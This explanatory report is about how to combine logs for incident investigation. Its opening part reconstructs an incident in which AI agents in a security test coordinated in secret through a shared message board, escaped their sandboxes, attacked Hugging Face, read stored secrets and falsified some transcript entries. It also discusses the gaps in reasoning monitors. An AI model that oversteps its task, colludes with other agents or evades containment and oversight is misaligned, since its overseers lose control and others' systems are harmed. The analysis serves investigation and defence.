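Hugging Face could infer the agents' motive only from their actions, and it concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The transcripts suggest a different aim. Many agents had decided that their tasks were impossible and had already worked out how to produce the secret strings, called flags, that count as proof of success. They worried that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked.

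OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. Their mistake explains much of what they did, and it would be very hard to detect in a log of commands. Even with the transcripts, accounts still differ somewhat, since OpenAI continues to describe the agents as looking for solutions online.

OpenAI also compared the message board with its test results. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI needed both records to see this pattern, which supports the view that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat.

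A single transcript could also mislead. The agent that started the main message board came to believe that many others had discovered messaging at the same moment, but the other agents' transcripts show that they found its messages and copied the method. An investigator with only the founder's transcript might have accepted its explanation and looked for a cause that affected all the agents at once.

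Some entries in OpenAI's table of events depend on more than one type of record. For July 8, a server's status code confirms that an agent wrote to the board. For 03:06 on July 13, the table lists a working attack on the package server that the agents were holding back until they signaled one another. A server log can show that the agents had prepared the attack, but not what they were waiting for.

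Tracing one stolen file requires records held by several parties. On July 12 an agent used the Modal customer's sandbox to download a private 731-megabyte file from a Hugging Face user's account. That evening an agent fetched the same file into OpenAI's environment through the package server. An investigator tracing the whole route would want Hugging Face's storage records, the sandbox's log and OpenAI's server log.

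The published timelines do not fully agree. According to Dubach, Hugging Face puts the first recovered command with full administrative rights on an outside sandbox at 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI puts the first confirmed access of this kind to the Modal customer's sandbox at 11:34, seven and a half hours later. The companies may be describing different sandboxes, OpenAI may have required stronger evidence before calling the access confirmed, or the earlier command may be missing from OpenAI's transcripts. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without the underlying logs.

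### How outsiders rebuilt the sequence

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries. Agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them, so the entries made up just over 70,000 separate messages and files. The researchers also received about 1,300 transcripts with the reasoning intact, many of them millions of tokens long.

Investigators had to work out which transcripts were relevant. OpenAI first selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity and missed agents whose part in the attack didn't show those signs. For the later selection, OpenAI took every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that contained the board's address followed by "zz", the letters with which agents began their messages.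 The shared address linked the transcripts, and this search found nearly all the agents that used the board.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. To estimate these, the researchers looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the steps in between evenly. Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at its 100th step and 10:30 at its 160th. Each step gets half a minute, so the 120th step falls at 10:10. The estimate will be wrong if one of those steps took twenty minutes and the rest took seconds.

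The researchers tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates fell within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These results make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and the trials covered only places with other known times nearby. The researchers also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that the agent had seen were right to within seconds, and the ten that were estimated were right to within a few minutes.

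OpenAI could therefore recover exact times, but not from the transcripts it had handed over, and it said that doing so for every action would take too much time and computing. This fragmentation within a single company mattered because the attack moved fast. The agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11, and by 05:04 they had posted its credentials on the board. A timing error of an hour, unlike one of a minute, could change the order of those events.

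Investigators could use the message board to check the order of events without relying on clocks, because an agent must post a message before another can read it. This is Lamport's rule about sending and receiving. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow an idea from one transcript to the next even where the times were doubtful.

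They also used the messages to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93, identified only the likely author for six, and could not trace one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The 95% confidence interval for the share of messages with an exact match is about 86% to 97%.

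The sample came from one board, so it can't show how much the agents did elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the package server. The researchers thought the figure was plausible but did not check it carefully. Agents also exchanged files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets, though apparently much less often.

### What remained missing

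Some transcripts stop early, but much of the lost activity disappeared when containers, the isolated environments in which agents run their commands, were reset. A reset wiped the recent part of an agent's transcript and its memory of that period, but left its messages on the board, which is therefore the better record of what was lost. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent that later noticed messages under its own name and could not remember sending them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what agents did after they found the board.

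Some transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified.

The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked, but they could not check transcripts against server logs themselves. As a result, they could not fully explain why a large share of the agents stopped at once at about 01:30 on July 12, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as leading coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed the agents but do not know why. The log of the system that starts and stops test runs would be the obvious place to look, but OpenAI's table of events has no entry for it.

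The number of attacker actions Hugging Face recovered fell by half between July 11 and July 12. Judging by the transcripts, the more likely reason is that most of the attackers had stopped running. With only its own records, Hugging Face might have attributed the drop to its defences or to a change of tactics.

There is even less evidence from before July 7. OpenAI replaced the package server on July 6 and told the researchers that the switch had erased the earlier message board, but it wrote in its technical report that staff had preserved the old server's storage. These statements could both be true if the new server started empty and the old disk was kept. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from that period.

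The researchers had nearly complete records, but there was too much for a small team to read, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers did not catch the model lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had.

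### Did separate records cause the failure?

The attacker's identity stayed unknown for days because the evidence was split between two companies. Whether combining the records would have prevented the attack depends on what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand.

| Date | What staff at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
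| June 27 | An alert about suspicious network scanning led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package server | They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses; tests resumed on July 7 |
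| July 17 | Hugging Face had published an account of an attack by a swarm of AI agents | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |

The alert of June 27 is strong evidence that fragmented logs were not the only problem. Responders traced a network alert to a particular test and found the message board. They had connected an infrastructure log to the agents' behaviour two weeks before the break-in, but they let the run continue. The failure was in escalation, since no rule required them to stop a test in which they knew agents were secretly working together.

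OpenAI reports that, as of July 5, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen such a board in May and responders had found one in June. Knowledge was fragmented between teams, too, and a shared identifier in the logs would not have fixed this. A common case file might have, if it had shown the same person all three observations. As it was, staff dealt with a compromised server but did not address the agents' habit of cooperating.

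The missed signal in May may have had the longest-lasting consequences. The model that led the attack was still in training while agents could use a message board and an unintended route to the internet. OpenAI later reviewed the model's reasoning from that period and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one training run. If someone had acted on the May signal, the model might have had less practice at it.

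Weak containment is a separate cause. Every sandbox depended on a shared server with unknown flaws, and an agent that took control of the server could get out. After OpenAI rebuilt it and fixed the known flaws, agents found another way to the internet in less than 47 hours. Better records could have made that flaw quicker to find, but would not have fixed it.

Poor containment also made the records less useful, because before July OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the package server. The credential in a server log could therefore show that an agent had connected, but not which one. The names that agents signed to their messages later helped investigators tell them apart, but such names are a poor substitute for identities assigned by the system.

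The delay after July 17 is the clearest case of harm caused by different organisations holding the records. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but the tests were still running. On July 19 agents took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these agents used key material that the earlier attackers had left on the package server. If OpenAI had recognised its own agents in Hugging Face's account of the attack on July 17, it would probably have stopped the tests and cleaned the server before July 19.

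Hugging Face caught the attack within about two days of the break-in, while OpenAI did not catch it until July 19. This suggests that reviewing different signals together, as Hugging Face did, helps detect attacks sooner, although the victim of a break-in also has more to notice. Response speed mattered too, since the agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

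### Would monitoring the reasoning have raised the alarm?

OpenAI already used software to monitor models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but mainly when its staff used models for coding. This monitoring largely did not cover the research runs that produced the attack. Their reasoning was stored, but nobody was reading it. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models. It claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

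The breach began early on July 11, so the alarm would have come by early July 10 at the latest, over nine days before the alert that started OpenAI's inquiry. This timing is plausible because agents had reached the internet by July 8 and set up the main message board that night, and two of them broke out of their sandboxes on July 9. In their reasoning, the agents were often blunt about what they were doing. One acknowledged that the attack was "outside intended scope" and carried on because its peers were doing the same.

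But OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident in detail, and it acknowledges that hindsight has improved its ability to find such behaviour. It has not published a false-alarm rate or any test of the monitor on runs its designers had not seen. The false-alarm rate matters because every ExploitGym task involves attacking software, so talk of exploits is normal and the monitor has to recognise when an agent turns to a target outside its task. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 runs, responders would receive 200 false alarms. Similar tools have also missed misconduct. When Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts for it, early searches overlooked behaviour that later ones found.

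Even with an earlier alarm, staff would have had to respond better than they did on June 27. OpenAI's new rules address this more directly than the monitor does. When the safety, security and research teams receive a severe alert, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the June 27 responders would have had to justify letting the test continue. OpenAI is also writing down who may stop a run and which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

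OpenAI is also adding more monitoring of its networks, accounts and individual machines. It does not mention a common identifier that would connect an alert to the reasoning of the agent that triggered it. Without one, responders may again have to find the right transcript by searching for telltale strings and estimating the time.

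## What do sensor records add when an AI system moves a machine?

The intrusion at Hugging Face took place entirely inside computers, so computer logs could capture both the agents' commands and their effects. When an AI system drives a car or moves a robot arm, the effects are physical. The software's log records what the system told the machine to do, but investigators need sensor logs to find out what was in front of the machine and how it actually moved.

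A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how misleading one log can be without the other. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Between 2.5 and 0.2 seconds before the impact, the car slowed from 44.6 to 40.5 mph. The software's log shows that it had begun to slow for a right turn at the next junction, but anyone who saw only the speed readings would probably conclude that it had recognised the danger and was braking. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, combined this log with several other records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

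### What the car detected in Tempe

Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo SUV, using radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Uber gave the NTSB data for the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads, and investigators used it to build a timeline of the last seconds.

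| Seconds before impact | What the driving system's log shows |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects her as an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary |
| 4.2 | The system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
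| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and so couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

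The last 1.2 seconds had a separate explanation. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and the design ruled out braking at that limit only to make an impact less severe.

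An investigator with only the raw radar and lidar data might have suspected the brakes, since the sensors had plainly detected the woman, while one with only the system's final commands might have suspected the sensors. The intermediate record made the fault clear because it showed how the software's interpretation of the sensor data changed.

Even with this very detailed log, investigators couldn't tell whether the car had started its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel, because of a slight communication delay.

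### What the operator was doing

The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse. She said that moments before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her flag unusual events. The NTSB checked her account against three records.

A camera facing into the car showed her taking a phone out of a backpack before the drive and putting it in the bottom of the center console. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards that spot. Her last glance there began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. But the phone was out of the camera's view, so the video alone couldn't show what she was looking at.

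The tablet's log ruled out her explanation, since she had last touched the tablet more than 19 minutes before the crash. The third record came from outside the car. Police obtained records from video-streaming companies showing that her account had played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58. A streaming record can't prove that anyone is watching, but together with the camera recording and the tablet log, it made other explanations unlikely. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed.

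Video can mislead too. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see much better there than the forward-facing recordings implied. In the recordings, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact, which suggests that even an attentive driver would have had almost no time to react. In a police test, however, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away, nearly ten seconds' drive at 45 mph. That distance is probably generous, because the officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew what the test was for, but it is still far greater than the video suggests.

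Sensor records also let engineers test how a crash might have gone differently. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's design disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo used the videos to model 20 variations of the woman's movements and simulated how its system would have responded. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is optimistic.

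Uber, Volvo's equipment and the streaming companies each held part of the evidence, but this did little harm because investigators obtained all of it. The more serious problem was that Uber filmed its operators but seldom looked at the footage. Managers made spot-checks, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy this way between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed footage of the operator in this crash. As with OpenAI's stored reasoning, the company had a useful record before the harm occurred and wasn't reviewing it.

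### Checking one recorder against another

Uber supplied the driving system's log and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of the sensor data. Investigators therefore relied on the company under investigation for much of their evidence. They could partly check it against data from the Volvo's factory-fitted control modules, which had saved between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact. Most of this data duplicated Uber's, and investigators verified that the two sources agreed on how the car had moved. They could not use the Volvo data to check how Uber's software had classified the woman, because the modules had no record of it.

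Aviation investigators routinely work with both an airliner's flight-data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude and speed, and its cockpit-voice recorder, which stores sound. To align the two recordings in time, investigators look for events that appear in both. For example, when a pilot presses a button to speak on the radio, the flight-data recorder can log the button press while the voice recorder picks up the words.

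Suppose the button press comes 500.0 seconds into one recording and the speech begins 512.4 seconds into the other, an offset of 12.4 seconds. If a second transmission ten minutes later gives an offset of 12.7 seconds, one recorder runs slightly faster than the other, and an alarm heard halfway between the two transmissions needs a correction of about 12.55 seconds. The warehouse cart's routine stops can be used to check its clock in the same way, except that aircraft designers can choose the shared events in advance.

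### Recorders that overwrite themselves

Few production cars keep as much data as Uber's test car did. Most crash recorders use a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which each new reading replaces the oldest one. A buffer with 200 slots that takes ten readings a second always contains the latest 20 seconds. Rules for crash recorders on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, define this stage, "capture", as buffering data in temporary, volatile storage, which loses its contents when the power goes off.

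The recorder copies the buffer into permanent memory only when something triggers it. Under US rules, the trigger is a physical event that exceeds a set threshold, or the deployment of an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. If nothing triggers the recorder, new data overwrites the buffer within seconds.

A recording trigger designed around the people inside a car can miss harm to people outside it. The Volvo's airbag control module counted a deceleration as sudden only if the car lost 7 mph within one second. The Tempe collision killed the woman, but 0.7 seconds after the impact the heavy SUV had slowed by only about 2 mph, and its airbags did not deploy. Uber's system was recording continuously, so the investigation did not depend on a trigger. If a similar crash involved a car that saved data only after a sudden deceleration, investigators might find no record of it. Near misses,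 from which engineers could learn a great deal, are even less likely to set off a recorder.

Data can also be lost even when the trigger works. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US road safety regulator, explains that a severe crash may cut the car's power before the recorder has finished copying the data. The recorder then needs enough reserve power, usually from capacitors, to finish, and a longer recording takes longer to copy.

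### How much a US crash recorder saves

Part 563, the US regulation on crash recorders, dates from 2006. It sets standards for recorders that carmakers choose to install, but does not require them to install one. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, estimates that over 99% of vehicles already have one. Recorders are mainly meant to show how the vehicle was moving just before a crash, including its speed, braking and throttle.

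The original rule for event data recorders required 5 seconds of data before the crash, at two readings a second. A later study for NHTSA found that 5 seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections or where a car left the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings for each item instead of ten.

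In the Tempe crash, a 5-second recording would have begun after the operator had looked down and after the radar had first detected the woman. At 45 mph, the car would have travelled about 10 metres between readings taken twice a second, or about 2 metres between readings taken ten times a second. Neither recording would show how the software had classified the woman, because a recorder of speed and braking does not store that information.

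Carmakers were due to meet the new standard by September 2027, but in May 2026 NHTSA postponed the deadline. A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must now comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. Carmakers had argued that larger memory and more backup power would force them to redesign existing models. Suppliers added that bigger capacitors might change the layout of circuit boards and require new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the changes needed only minor software work and a little more memory.

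NHTSA kept the 20-second requirement but accepted the carmakers' timetable, which it estimated would save the industry between $36 million and $90 million. Cars stay on the road for many years, so investigators will still be working with 5-second recordings long after 2031.

### Was a person or the system driving?

A recording of speed and braking may not show whether a person or the software was in control. The United Nations body that sets international vehicle standards has developed a separate device to record this, the data storage system for automated driving. Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, says it is meant to record the driving system's status and any malfunctions, so that investigators can establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the driving system and the driver.

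Crash recorders and automated-driving recorders have separate rules, although one UN working group drafts both. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*, UN Regulations 160 and 169 cover crash recorders, with 169 applying to heavy vehicles. Regulation 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help, covers the automated-driving recorder. That recorder must log events such as the system abandoning a lane change.

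On June 24, 2026, UNECE adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. UN News (2026) reports that the new rules require every vehicle they cover to have an automated-driving recorder, so that safety-relevant data is "recorded and available for oversight".

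| | US crash recorder | UN automated-driving recorder |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How was the vehicle moving before the crash? | Who or what was in control, and was the system working? |
| Typical contents | Speed, braking, throttle | Status of the system and the driver, malfunctions, selected events |
| Period and rate | 5 seconds at 2 readings a second; under the amended rule, 20 seconds at 10 | Varies by item; a 2026 proposal would require images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a trigger |

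GlobalAutoRegs describes the proposal on images, which concerned a draft of the new regulation. Images could help show whether the system had misread the road, which a list of system states can't do. In Tempe, 7 seconds of images would have covered the whole time Uber's system was tracking the woman. Saving the images would still depend on a trigger, so collisions that barely slow the car could still be missed.

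The UN recorder also has to serve more than one purpose. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, describe the working group as defining data both for investigating incidents and for monitoring the safety of automated vehicles. Courts may want the same data to decide who should pay for a crash. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working party agreed the data could serve this purpose, but that liability was not the recorder's main goal. A device can therefore meet the UN's aims even if an injured person can't easily obtain the recording.

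### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Access to the recording became a central dispute after a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

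Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. Before the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida issued its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (June 2025), which listed the facts both sides agreed on, many of them from the car's data. The car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV. It gave no warning about any of them and did not apply its emergency brakes.

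The data gave some times to the thousandth of a second. The driver was pressing the accelerator, so the car displayed a notice that its cruise control would not brake. The impact came 66 seconds later, so a crash recorder that saves 20 seconds would have missed the notice. The data also showed that in three months of ownership, the driver had received 23 "strikeouts", which the system imposes for inattentive driving. He had often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and restarted Autopilot. This history helped the plaintiffs argue that Tesla knew of the misuse and had done too little about it.

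According to the order, Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact and displayed an alert, with no reason given for the shutdown. The order also quotes a statement that the driver received no alerts between the cruise-control notice and the crash. Despite the precise times, these accounts conflict unless the second one leaves out the shutdown alert.

The two sides also disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking. If it had, engineers would have to consider whether Tesla should have designed the function to stay on; otherwise, they would have to explain why it did not brake for an SUV that the car had detected. A log of which functions were active at each moment, the kind of information the UN recorder is meant to store, could have narrowed this dispute.

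Electrek (2025), a news site that covers electric vehicles, reports that within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" containing video, data from the car's internal network and crash-recorder data. The car deleted its own copy once Tesla's server had confirmed receipt. Police repeatedly tried to get the snapshot, and the plaintiffs spent years trying to establish that it existed.

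Tesla claimed in the lawsuit that the data could not be found, according to a Washington Post report quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*. The plaintiffs' lawyers then gave a forensic copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer to greentheonly, a hacker who recovers data from damaged Teslas. Within minutes he found key data that the computer had marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Computers often leave a deleted file's contents in place until new data overwrites them, so the data might have been lost if the car's computer had stayed in use for longer.

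Electrek accuses Tesla of deliberately withholding the data and misleading the police. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and awarded about $243 million against it. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing in part that the judge had wrongly admitted the evidence about the data and that this had prejudiced its case. The judge refused to set the verdict aside, and Claims Journal (2026) reported in February 2026 that Tesla was likely to appeal. The jury considered claims about the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so the verdict is not a finding that Tesla hid data.

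The main problem in Key Largo was who controlled the records, rather than fragmentation. The snapshot combined video, internal messages and crash data within minutes, which is close to what an advocate of combined records would want. But it went to the company with the most to lose from it, and the car then deleted the only other copy. Combining records can therefore make an investigation harder if a single interested party controls them.

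Keeping a copy in the car would help, but a group from the engineering association IEEE warned in comments to NHTSA that someone with access to a car's diagnostic port could delete the crash data. The group wants carmakers to lock the data with encrypted keys and guarantee access for the car's owner and anyone else with a legal right to it. If the owner is the driver who caused the crash, an injured pedestrian would still need a court order or the owner's consent to get the data.

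### Recorders for other robots

The US and UN rules cover road vehicles, not robots in warehouses, hospitals or homes. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, two British robot ethics researchers, proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight-data recorder. Their "ethical black box" would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot had caused an accident.

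The internal state is the harder part to specify. In Tempe it included the software's classification of the woman, which engineers could read as a short list of labels. Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements and may produce no label or written plan in between. To investigate a mistake, engineers might have to rerun the model, which requires the same version and settings, as with a language-model agent. The recorder would also have to save the images exactly as the model received them, because the model might produce a different movement from compressed video.

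## Which technical methods make separate records joinable?

In the warehouse collision, the investigator had to consider 240 gateway commands because the cart's log did not record which ones the cart had received. Large websites have a similar problem when one click sets off calls to dozens of services, and their engineers solve it with distributed tracing. The first service gives the request an identifier, every later call includes it, and each service records it in its own log. The logs can stay with separate custodians, since anyone who has the identifier can ask each custodian for the matching entries.

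### Following one request from log to log

*Trace Context* (2021), a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a format for such identifiers. It uses a short line of text, called traceparent, that is sent in the header of a web request. The line has four fields, all in hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f).

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | Which version of the format the sender used |
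| Trace-id | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | The whole request, from start to finish |
| Parent-id | b7ad6b7169203331 | The operation that made this particular call |
| Flags | 01 | Whether the caller may have recorded the call |

A service that receives a request without this header creates a trace-id, preferably at random, and an identifier for its own operation, called the parent-id. It sends both with any call it makes. The next service keeps the trace-id but replaces the parent-id with an identifier for its own operation before making further calls. In W3C's example, the trace-id stays the same as a request passes from one vendor's tracing system to another's and back. A companion header, tracestate, holds up to 32 entries in which vendors can add their own identifiers.

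In tracing tools, a span is the record of one operation. Each span contains its own identifier and that of the operation that started it. These links form a tree of spans under a single trace-id, according to http.dev, a reference site on web technology.

Suppose the warehouse had used this system. The instruction to take a pallet to bay 12 starts a trace, and the three companies' logs contain these spans, shown here with shortened identifiers:

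| Operation | Whose log | Own identifier | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent receives the instruction | Agent's operator | a1 | none |
| Agent sends the cart to bay 12 | Agent's operator | a2 | a1 |
| Gateway sends "turn" | Gateway's supplier | b1 | a2 |
| Agent orders a stop | Agent's operator | a3 | a1 |
| Gateway sends "stop" | Gateway's supplier | b2 | a3 |
| Cart brakes | Cart's manufacturer | c1 | b2 |

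The investigator starts with the braking, c1, and finds that its parent is b2. Only one of the gateway's 240 candidate commands has that identifier. That command's parent, a3, leads to the place in the transcript where the agent ordered the stop. The trace-id alone would not have singled out this command, because every command of the trip shares it and about twelve of them fall within the six-second window.

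With the identifiers, investigators can also answer two questions that matching by content left unanswered. If the gateway repeats "stop" until the cart acknowledges it, and gives each repeat its own identifier, the cart's log shows which copy the cart obeyed. If the cart's software names a parent only when a command triggered the brakes, an entry with no parent means something else triggered them, such as the bumper touching the shelf. The supplier can also look up b2 and release that one line without disclosing the other 239.

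The tree shows part of the order without a clock, because a call must begin before the operation it starts, as in Lamport's rule about messages. It doesn't show whether the agent made call a2 or call a3 first, because both have the same parent.

Before the accident, the gateway's supplier and the cart's manufacturer would have to agree on where to put the identifier, because W3C wrote its format for web requests and the carts receive commands by radio. The manufacturer would also have to change the cart's software so that it logs what it receives. The four fields hold only 26 bytes of data, so sending them should be practical even over a slow link.

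### What OpenTelemetry records about a model

A trace shows which operations belong together, but engineers still have to decide what each span should contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that produces tools for collecting traces and logs, publishes lists of standard field names called semantic conventions. Those for generative AI cover model calls, agent runs and tool use. The table draws on OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

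| Operation | What the span normally contains, if available | What it contains only if the deployer opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested, model that answered, response identifier, number of tokens, reason the model stopped | System prompt, chat history, model's output, tool definitions |
| Agent run | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | System prompt, chat history, model's output |
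| Tool call | Tool's name, identifier of the call, type of any error | Arguments sent to the tool and the result it returned |

In the auth.py example, the default record would show that the file-editing tool ran and whether it reported an error, but not which file the agent edited or what it wrote.

Reasoning text is apparently opt-in too, since OpenTelemetry's Python code treats "reasoning" as a type of message content, and message content is off by default. Opting in doesn't give the deployer anything that the model's developer withholds, so with many commercial models the span would contain a summary or nothing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists reasoning tokens among the additions in version 1.41 of the conventions, but these are only a count, not the text.

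By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out the text of inputs and outputs because it is often large and sensitive. A company that keeps this setting can therefore have a well-linked trace from which an investigator can learn very little about why the agent acted. Ezell and colleagues instead advise storing complete inputs and outputs by default.

A deployer who wants the text can put it in the spans themselves, but OpenTelemetry considers this suitable mainly for test environments. For live systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference in the span, so that engineers can look at traces without having access to users' conversations. OpenTelemetry's document still lists a common format for these references as a task to be done. Until one exists, each company has to invent its own, and an outside investigator has to learn it.

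The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that by August 21 they were still marked "Development" and had no official release there. According to Greptime, the core concepts have settled, but field names may still change and there is no public timetable for a stable version. The logs of two companies, or of one company before and after an update, may therefore use different names for the same thing. Custodians can reduce this confusion by recording which version of the conventions they used.

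Security teams have a common format of their own, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which Amazon Web Services, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022. It defines types of event, such as a login, a file change or a network connection, and standard field names for each. If one firewall labels the sender's address "src" and another labels it "client_ip", a converter can put both in the same OCSF field so an investigator can search them together. OCSF has a field for an identifier that links related events, but a converter can't fill it if the original log had no such identifier. A converter can also give the same label to entries with different meanings, such as the gateway's "stop" and the cart's.

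### Measuring the clock offset

The warehouse investigator can use the identifier to find which command the cart carried out, but not how long the cart took to carry it out. The investigator can measure that time only if the two clocks agree or the investigator knows how much they differ.

With NTP, a computer sends a message to a time server and gets a reply, and the two machines record when each message was sent and received. The stop command and its acknowledgement provide the same four times, which show that the cart's clock was between 1.6 and 3.2 seconds slow. NTP's calculation treats the transit times in both directions as equal, so it would give the midpoint, 2.4 seconds. The two messages spent a total of 1.6 seconds in transit, so this estimate can be wrong by at most half of that, 0.8 seconds.

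The cart's clock was actually 3 seconds slow. The estimate is off by 0.6 seconds because the command took 1.4 seconds to arrive and the acknowledgement took only 0.2. NTP software reduces such errors by measuring repeatedly and favouring the quickest exchanges. If the radio link is quiet and the two messages spend a total of only 20 milliseconds in transit, the error can't exceed 10 milliseconds.

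Suppose the cart made a measurement like that shortly before the collision and logged that its clock was 3.00 seconds slow. The investigator adds 3 seconds to the cart's times, which puts the command's arrival 1.4 seconds after the gateway sent it and the braking a tenth of a second later. The radio link therefore caused nearly all of the delay.

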